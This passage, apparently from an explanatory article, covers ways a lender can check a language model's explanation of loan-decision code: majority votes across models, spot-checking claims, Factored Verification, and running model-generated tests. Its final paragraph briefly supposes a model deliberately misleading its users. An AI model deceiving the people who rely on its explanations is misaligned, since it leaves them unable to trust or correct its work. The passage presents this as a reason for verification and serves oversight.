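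Asking several models and taking a vote has the same weakness. If three models are each wrong 15% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. But if all three make the same mistake, they agree on a wrong answer. Disagreement is more useful than agreement, because the lender can see from it which part of the code to read. A single objection should therefore be enough to prompt a check, although using more models will also produce more false alarms.

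### Checking a sample of claims

A person can also check a random sample of the explanation's claims against the code, which is a good way to discover that an explanation is generally unreliable. If 20% of its claims are wrong, a sample of 20 has about a 99% chance of including at least one wrong claim.

Sampling is much worse at finding a rare mistake. If an explanation contains 200 claims and two are wrong, a sample of 20 has only a 19% chance of including at least one of them. Even if all 20 are correct, the lender can't confidently rule out an error rate as high as about 14%.

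Language models can check every claim instead. *Factored Verification* (2023) did this for summaries of academic papers, using a language model to split each summary into claims, check them one by one and revise the summary. The revised summaries had fewer detected errors for every model tested, but many remained. Because a language model did each step, the check could repeat the original misunderstanding. Neither people nor models can find omissions by checking claims, because if an explanation leaves out a rule, such as automatic approval for existing customers, it contains no claim about that rule to check.

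### Asking for evidence that runs

Kang and colleagues had more success when they used a language model to turn each comment into tests and then ran the tests on the code. For the function that supposedly raised an error, a test can call it with zero and check whether the error occurs. The code passed significantly more of the tests when the comment was accurate. Nine other automatic methods, including asking GPT-3 directly, showed no significant relationship with accuracy.

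Running the code helps because the result doesn't depend on the model's description of it. But the model still chooses the inputs and expected results, so the tests can repeat a mistake in the code. If the model wrongly applies the lender's threshold of 40,000 to monthly income, its code, explanation and tests may all contain that error, and every test will then pass. A loan officer can expose the mistake by supplying a few real cases with the correct decisions, because those examples don't come from the model.

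Tests also can't settle claims about what a developer intended. One generated comment implied that a function accepted every compression method on a list, but the developer had commented that only four were supported. That restriction did not appear anywhere in the function.

If a model were deliberately misleading its users, they would have even more reason to insist on evidence they could check themselves. A failing test shows a fault once someone confirms the expected result is right. Passing tests can make an explanation more believable, but they cover only the inputs tried, so a lender that needs to know the program never does certain things still needs a proof or someone to read the code carefully.
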